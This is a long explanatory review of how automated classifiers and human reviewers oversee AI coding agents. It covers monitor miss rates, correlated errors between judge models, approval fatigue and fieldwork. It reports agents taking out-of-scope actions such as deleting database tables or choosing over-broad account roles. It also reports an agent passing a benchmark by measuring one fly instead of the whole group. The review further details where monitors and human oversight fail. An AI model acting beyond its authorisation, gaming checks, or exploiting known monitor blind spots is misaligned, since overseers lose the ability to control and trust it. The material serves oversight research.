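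In this comparison, auto mode used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's classifier model, so the results reflect its design more than the product customers use. The design does seem to matter, because when Wu and colleagues kept the same agent and approving model inside Claude Code and changed only the method of checking, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent.

They also tested whether a model could work out the effects without running the command. The comparison covers the hidden-tool tasks:

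| What Caper's approving model received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model prevented slightly more harm when it predicted the effects of commands than when it observed them, but its predictions were so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless commands. It could tell the twins apart only when it observed the effects. In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the agent's command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

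Caper cannot undo a message sent to another computer, so it has to cut off the network during trial runs, and commands that need a remote service may behave differently as a result. It checks only shell commands. The approving model still has to decide whether the user would want a command's effects, because deleting the same files may be the purpose of one task and a serious mistake in another.

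Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of its classifier in which Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it information about who can see a code repository, which changes are unsaved and where sensitive data may go. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and it missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

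The added context may not account for the whole improvement, because other things changed too. The attacks were also more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7 per cent figure does not apply to normal use. Still, the improvement is consistent with the other studies. Context matters because sending code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. In March, however, adding tool results and the agent's explanations had made the classifier worse. The newer facts probably worked better because they are short, bear directly on a rule and do not depend on the agent's account of events.

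### Why several monitors may share errors

A company might hope to catch more by adding a second monitor that runs on a different model. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two monitors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of cases that both get wrong:

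p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of unsuitable actions and their misses are independent, both miss 4 per cent of them. If the misses have a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 9.8 per cent, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 8.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, when they read each model's verdicts on true and false claims from its internal activity. Choosing models from different families made little difference to the share of false claims that both accepted, which was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher across families.

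More capable models may not fix the weaknesses of automated monitors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how much their mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The overlap was greater among more capable models, even when different companies had developed them.

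Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51 against 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version). This preference could affect monitoring in a product such as Qwen Code, whose agent and monitor ran on the same model in the test by Yang and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the misses there.

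Larger panels gain less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

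How often all the models fail on the same question varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, but at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. When at least one model is right, a combination can help if it can identify which one, but a majority vote may fail to do so. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best model's 90.5 per cent.

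These studies all used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors of agents. A second monitor is more promising if it also receives different inputs. Auto mode's two stages receive the same information, but the program that scans for prompt injection reads the tool results, which the classifier never gets.

### Which misses better inputs would cure

Monitors do best when the request and the command together reveal the problem. Auto mode missed few of the synthetic data leaks. In a later experiment, it blocked 89 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, while 1,053 human testers caught only 13.6 per cent of them. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch without needing any information about the company.

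These results mostly concern agents that are trying to help. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

When a monitor misses a problem because it lacks a fact that software can look up, better inputs should often prevent the miss. For example, the monitor can get the owner of a job, the visibility of a repository or the contents of a Makefile directly from the system concerned, instead of relying on the agent's description. Unstated limits on what the agent may do are harder to supply, because they have to come from a person. The experiments with scope statements suggest that a single sentence can be enough, if the person knows what to write.

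Monitors also miss some unauthorised actions even when they have the relevant information. The classifier that accepted "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push had the user's exact words. Codex's monitor rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A stricter rule for combining the two ratings would have stopped those 16 without any new input. In the force-push case, the monitor could ask the user. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, but did not measure how many questions this would create.

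None of these methods would reliably protect the sixth server in the restart example. The command matches the request, and a trial run would show the same cleared memory on all nine machines. Unless the monitor can read the booking, it would have to flag every restart for a person to check.

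## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

Flagging a restart protects the sixth server only if someone reads the flag and stops the restart. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most people failed to stop far more obvious dangers.

### One dangerous prompt in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

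The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6, which gives the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

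Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, presumably because the danger in the missed commands was harder for anyone to see. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed.

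The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked quickly.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier, so the catch rates do not show which performed better overall. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. Still, the gap in catch rates is too large for a modest bias in the choice of commands to reverse.

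A more important limitation is that the testers had almost no situational knowledge. They had no project of their own, no colleagues whose files they might recognise, and nothing to lose by approving. The danger was visible in the command's text, which the classifier could read as well as they could. The experiment is therefore good evidence about habitual clicking but provides little evidence about informed supervision. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

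In one respect, real prompts can be harder to judge than those in the experiment. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. Like the Makefile command described earlier, it looks routine but can do harm that the prompt does not show.

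### How to test informed supervision

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise during development. A test of informed supervision could use the paired tasks that Wu and colleagues built for AI approvers. In a version for people, the hidden difference between a dangerous action and its safe counterpart would be a fact that only some participants have been told.

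Suppose developers supervise an agent on their own project for several days. On the first day, a colleague tells a randomly chosen half of them that the sixth server is reserved for a client, and tells the other half that the seventh is. Later, among many routine requests, the agent proposes restarting each of these servers. Everyone sees the same two requests, but which one is harmful depends on what they were told. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompts would need to be real.

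The miss rate and false-alarm rate of an automated monitor that receives only the requests would add up to 100 per cent, as in the hidden-fact argument. If the supervisors stopped 60 per cent of restarts of the reserved server and 10 per cent of the others, their rates would add up to 50 per cent (40 + 10). The 50-point difference would measure what their knowledge contributed. The experimenters could vary the number of routine requests that come first to find out how quickly approval fatigue reduces this contribution. They could also ask afterwards who remembered the reservation, to distinguish people who forgot it from those who remembered it and still approved the restart.

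Such an experiment would need only about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30 and 50 per cent. Nobody appears to have run it, so the evidence on informed supervision has to come from experiments with other aims.

### Long watches, rare targets and slow recovery

The decline during Anthropic's sessions resembles one that Norman Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that.

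The parallel is imperfect because Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do and couldn't go back to a jump they had missed. An approval prompt stays on the screen until the user clicks, so people can't miss it in the same way. But they can click without reading it, especially if they are keen to get back to their own work.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop each search sooner. A laboratory test that makes bad actions common will therefore tend to make reviewers look better than they are. This favours Anthropic's design, which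 has only one dangerous command per session.

A supervisor who notices a problem may have to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied this by having people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, with varying amounts of control left to the person. After the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had turned them from active participants into passive ones. Wright, Chen and colleagues, summarizing the experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), note that an intermediate level of automation helped people perceive the situation but not understand it.

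Anthropic's testers only had to click "no", but someone who stops an agent halfway through moving a database must also work out which records it has already moved. The finding therefore probably matters more for people who supervise long tasks than for people who approve single commands.

### The US Army's convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues measured automation bias directly in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 people recruited through a university. The participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to each person, 6 of them wrong. Messages from the commander gave the grounds for rejecting the wrong suggestions, but they arrived among other messages, some meant for other units.

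This study is closer to informed supervision than Anthropic's experiment, because participants had received a fact that should have changed their decision and had to remember to use it. One group saw only the agent's suggestions, a second also saw the reason for each suggestion, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it. In the first experiment, participants had information only about hazards on the current route. In the second, they also had information about the suggested alternative.

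| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current route only** | | | |
| No reasons | 3.25 | 0.75 | 14.1 |
| Reasons | 1.14 | 0.93 | 15.9 |
| Reasons and age | 2.65 | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| **Both routes** | | | |
| No reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Reasons and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

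In the first experiment, participants accepted more than half of the agent's wrong suggestions when given no reasons for them, and fewer than one in five when given reasons. Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous, and that ambiguity encourages people to go along with the agent. For example, a warning that is four hours old may or may not still hold.

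In the second experiment, the agent's reasons made no significant difference. Participants who knew about both routes accepted few wrong suggestions even without seeing reasons, but they also rejected about 31 per cent of the good suggestions, compared with 6 per cent in the first experiment. Among people who saw reasons without ages, those with the extra information about the route made fewer correct decisions (13.3 against 15.9). Knowing more about the situation seems to have made people more willing to overrule the agent but no better at choosing when to do so, as with Meehl's clinicians and their supposed exceptions.

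Whether that was a bad trade depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Without reasons, knowing about both routes prevented 2.25 wrong acceptances per person and added 3 wrong rejections. It was worthwhile if a wrong acceptance was more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, which seems likely for a convoy that might drive into an ambush. With reasons, it prevented only 0.24 wrong acceptances and added 2.87 wrong rejections, so a wrong acceptance would have to be more than about 12 times as harmful. These comparisons are between two separate experiments with different participants, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

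### When the agent's steps look reasonable

Explanations were less helpful to people reviewing a modern computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lists each step it takes, with its reasons and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

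One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which only half of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The others presumably had the knowledge to correct the assumption, but nothing prompted them to connect where they lived with the price.

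The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written account linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

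In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared it with the original display. Participants judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, but 12 participants were too few to establish a difference that small. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

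The checklist may have caused some of that false confidence. The researchers gave a green tick to every requirement that the agent claimed in its record to have met, even if the claim was false, so the checklist participants saw mostly repeated the agent's own account. Participants could search the web themselves, but a row of ticks gave them little incentive to. In the convoy experiments, people could compare the agent's reason with the commander's messages. This difference may be why reasons helped in the first convoy experiment and did so little here, though the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

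Following an agent's steps can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices such as sharing data. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others, with the option of stopping it. When supervising the agent, people avoided the manipulation more often than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. But they reported noticing fewer dark patterns, and several had looked only at the item the agent selected.

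The agent accounted for part of the improvement. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. With people supervising, the avoidance rate was at least 91 per cent in each of those 11 tasks, but between 25 and 82 per cent in the other 5. People therefore did worst on the decisions that the agent would have escalated to them. They often succeeded by ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have stopped a harmless task.

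### Busy checking that finds nothing

Most of these reviewers judged an agent's work from what the agent showed them. Programmers can test the work themselves, but they may still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks, for which a coding agent wrote the first version. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that the supplied checks revealed, and in two it had a fault that the checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

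Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. They were rarely idle. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks, but many of these efforts could not have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 65 |
| Tested a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
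| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without passing through all these stages. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not understand what it meant, which Gaube and colleagues would call a failure of interpretation.

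Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 per cent of the missed defects that had a confidence rating. A manager would therefore learn little by asking supervisors whether they are sure. Time looked more informative, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 per cent.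 Their checks became better targeted, though no more frequent.

### What expertise adds

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that skill in the task helped, while experience with agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense because someone who has never written billing code may not think to test a refund.

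Experts may also look for different signs than novices do. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators let it work alone for longer, but stepped in when they saw it navigating inefficiently. A count of interventions would not show this difference.

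*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives the most direct example of people supplying knowledge. A person working with a team of AI agents on X-ray experiments noticed that the agents' measurements kept falling on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 millimetres. The agents then found and corrected the fault in the code. In another case, the person saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person could tell when a result made no physical sense.

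Across three experiments, the person caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by the team's specialised agents. These figures are not far from the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, but they mean different things. The agents caught many errors themselves, and there was no comparison group without a person, so the person's share does not show how many more errors would have got through if the person had not been there.

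### What carries over to real supervision

The direction of these effects probably carries over to supervising agents at work better than their size does, because long runs of harmless requests, rare problems and plausible output are all common there. In some ways the experiments may overstate how well reviewers perform. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, and two thirds of the coding tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than a supervisor whose agent makes one unsuitable decision in a thousand.

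Other differences favour real supervisors. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. Someone watching an agent near their own production database has a stronger motive to check than a paid tester, and may recognise a name on the screen that means nothing to a stranger. The experiments give no reliable estimate of how much these advantages help. The aquarium task and the convoy are reasons not to assume they help a lot, since in both cases people approved a wrong result despite having the fact that should have stopped them.

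The comparison between people and software applies only to dangers similar to those tested. Anthropic's result is a strong reason to let a classifier first check commands whose text plainly reveals the harm. It does not give the catch rate for the sixth server, where the danger lies outside the command's text.

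## Usage records and fieldwork on the supervision of agents

Unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, ordinary users of Claude Code have a stake in the code they approve. Yet Anthropic's records show that they approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. When the agent presents a plan for the work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time.

### What an approval rate can hide

An approval rate does not measure how carefully people read prompts. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of which propose unsuitable actions, and each user approves 97 per cent. One might reject all 10 unsuitable actions and 20 harmless ones, while the other rejects 30 harmless actions and approves all 10 unsuitable ones. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

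The steps users take to avoid prompts are clearer evidence of impatience. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. The 97 per cent figure excludes all actions that ran without a prompt, and it probably underrepresents the people least inclined to read prompts.

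When researchers ask, people report being rather more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Two thirds were less willing to approve requests that did not fit the task, which is compatible with a 3 per cent rejection rate if such requests are rare.

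Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not necessarily check the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these careful reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who had not (70 against 43 per cent), even after the researchers accounted for how long and how often they had used agents.

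### Why people reject plans

People probably push back on plans because plans concern what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also intervened mostly because the agent was not doing what they wanted. Their most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

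Rejecting a plan is also milder than rejecting a command. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues went through several drafts with the agent, asking, for instance, why the code needed two classes, so a rejection may only mean that the plan needs revising. People who ask for a plan have also already decided to spend time on it. The gap between 39 and 3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that people are thirteen times as vigilant about plans, but it does suggest that planning is a good time for them to contribute what they know, before a misunderstanding leads to a series of plausible commands.

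### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

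Users' reasons for interrupting agents give this reading some support. A model classified 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32 per cent the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. This category roughly matches situational knowledge, although it combines facts the agent could not have known with mistakes it could have avoided. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can notice these problems without following the work, and some of Dhanorkar's interviewees spotted trouble just because a run was taking unusually long.

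Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them, and the product's default settings steered new users towards approving every step. Interruptions would also rise as more users switched approvals off, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while one who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. If sessions were equally long, and users always interrupted 21 per cent of turns in sessions without approvals and 1 per cent in other sessions, the overall rate would rise from 5 to 9 per cent when the share of sessions without approvals rose from a fifth to two fifths. The change of mode could then account for the whole increase, without anyone becoming more alert. A smaller difference in interruption rates between the modes would account for part of it.

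People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start than those who stopped using the product earlier. The number of interventions also depends on the agent as well as the supervisor. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The technology site The Decoder was more skeptical of the main result, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

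Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with closer checks elsewhere. They compared how much autonomy developers granted in 11 kinds of development work with how they approved seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy more often approved the action without close review, and the survey found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. How much autonomy people granted also depended far more on the person than on the kind of work. The data are self-reported by volunteers and measure autonomy granted rather than experience, but the results are evidence against the more reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's records.

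Knowledge of the task seems to help more clearly than familiarity with the tool. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a model rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by telling the agent which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing the case it got wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts achieved a success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up in 19 per cent of these sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. Part of this pattern is circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Anthropic also could not see whether the work proved useful afterwards.

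### Severe harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found that harm scoring 7 or higher, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

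These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the comparison could come out differently for all sessions. The first two rows of this table are invented:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with severe unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but more harm in total. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, for example because a blocked command triggers a review. Anthropic has not said how often the pipeline flags each kind of session.

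Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode did not become the default until August. Someone about to change a production database may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, and severe harm is much more likely there than in a practice project. Alternatively, more cautious people may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look better than it is. Some manual sessions may also have included commands that a standing rule allowed to run without a prompt.

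A grading model also has access only to the session, so it can't determine whether a database that appeared live was a copy, or whether the user had agreed the deletion with a colleague beforehand. If it resembles the auto-mode classifier, it may also mistake the same vague requests for consent and miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, which would bias the results in favour of auto mode.

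We therefore can't conclude that switching from manual approval to auto mode would cut severe harm by more than half. But the finding is hard to reconcile with manual approval reliably stopping such actions, and the experiment with paid testers also suggests that it doesn't.

### The answer that came from one fly

Usage records rarely show what a supervisor knew, but fieldwork by Passi and Singh (2026) does. *The Oversight Fallacy*, their report for the research institute Data & Society, follows a computational biology team that was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team ran the agents on prepared tasks and then examined the results, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously, so the fieldwork mainly concerns people checking finished work.

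One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. Tracking software had already estimated every fly's forward speed in each frame. The laboratory calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The agent instead picked one fly and used its data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the range the benchmark accepted.

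The scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An agent's method matters even when its answer is correct. Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second. The average is 6, and so is the third fly's result, so a check that accepts anything from 5.5 to 6.5 will pass an agent that measured only the third fly. If the fifth fly had sped up by 20, the correct answer would be 8, but the agent would still report 6. Measuring one fly also can't show how much flies differ, which a biologist needs to know before deciding whether the light has a general effect.

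Ryo knew how the agent should have obtained the number, while the check contained only the number. But anyone in the laboratory could have written down the rule "compute per fly, then average", and the agent's departure from it was visible in the record of the run. A revised check could require a result for every fly, or change one fly's data and test whether the answer changes. A monitor that had the rule and could read the agent's code might also have caught the shortcut. Passi and Singh do not report testing these remedies, but the changes seem straightforward once someone has realised that an agent might skip the step.

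### A plausible plot, one frame out

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). It had to calculate the leg tip's speed from its position, smooth out the jitter, and label speeds below 20 as stance and those above as swing. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to line them up with a second file that marked the walking periods.

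Ryo's first check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds and relies on knowing how flies walk.

It does not reveal a smaller error that Ryo also described. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one frame. The program runs without errors, the lines still alternate and the plot looks plausible. If each stance and each swing lasts ten frames, one label in ten is wrong, always at the moment when the leg lifts or lands. The total time in swing stays almost the same, so a check of that total would pass as well.

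Software could detect this error better than an expert looking at a plot. A test recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame would expose the shift at once. Someone still has to suspect the problem and build the test, but running the test needs no expert judgement.

Other knowledge is harder to turn into a check without blocking good work. Ryo liked the cutoff because he could see it on the graph, but he accepted that a trained classifier might be an equally valid way to separate stance from swing. A check that required the cutoff would raise false alarms by rejecting the classifier. The scientist needs a method that suits the data, and it is hard to list every method that does.

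The team also debated how much of the method to write into the instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, which would spoil the test. That objection doesn't apply in ordinary work, where the user would gladly hand over the solution, but spelling out every step takes time and can defeat the purpose of delegating. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

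Reading agents' logs afterwards also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

### How experienced developers save time

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and they mostly skimmed the logs when they looked at them. They usually delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so people who leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

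Many relied on shortcuts to review finished work. They assumed the agent had followed the plan they had agreed with it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and changed files for anything odd. When a subject was new to them, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go after knowing the language for less than a month, and said every line of the code "looked legit".

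The fly case shows the risk of relying on tests, since an agent can produce an acceptable number by an unacceptable method. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their answers more if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because different models often make the same mistakes. One developer avoided such shortcuts on serious work and read and approved every line, because colleagues would depend on the developer's understanding of it when they decided how to connect their systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of material, not as laziness.

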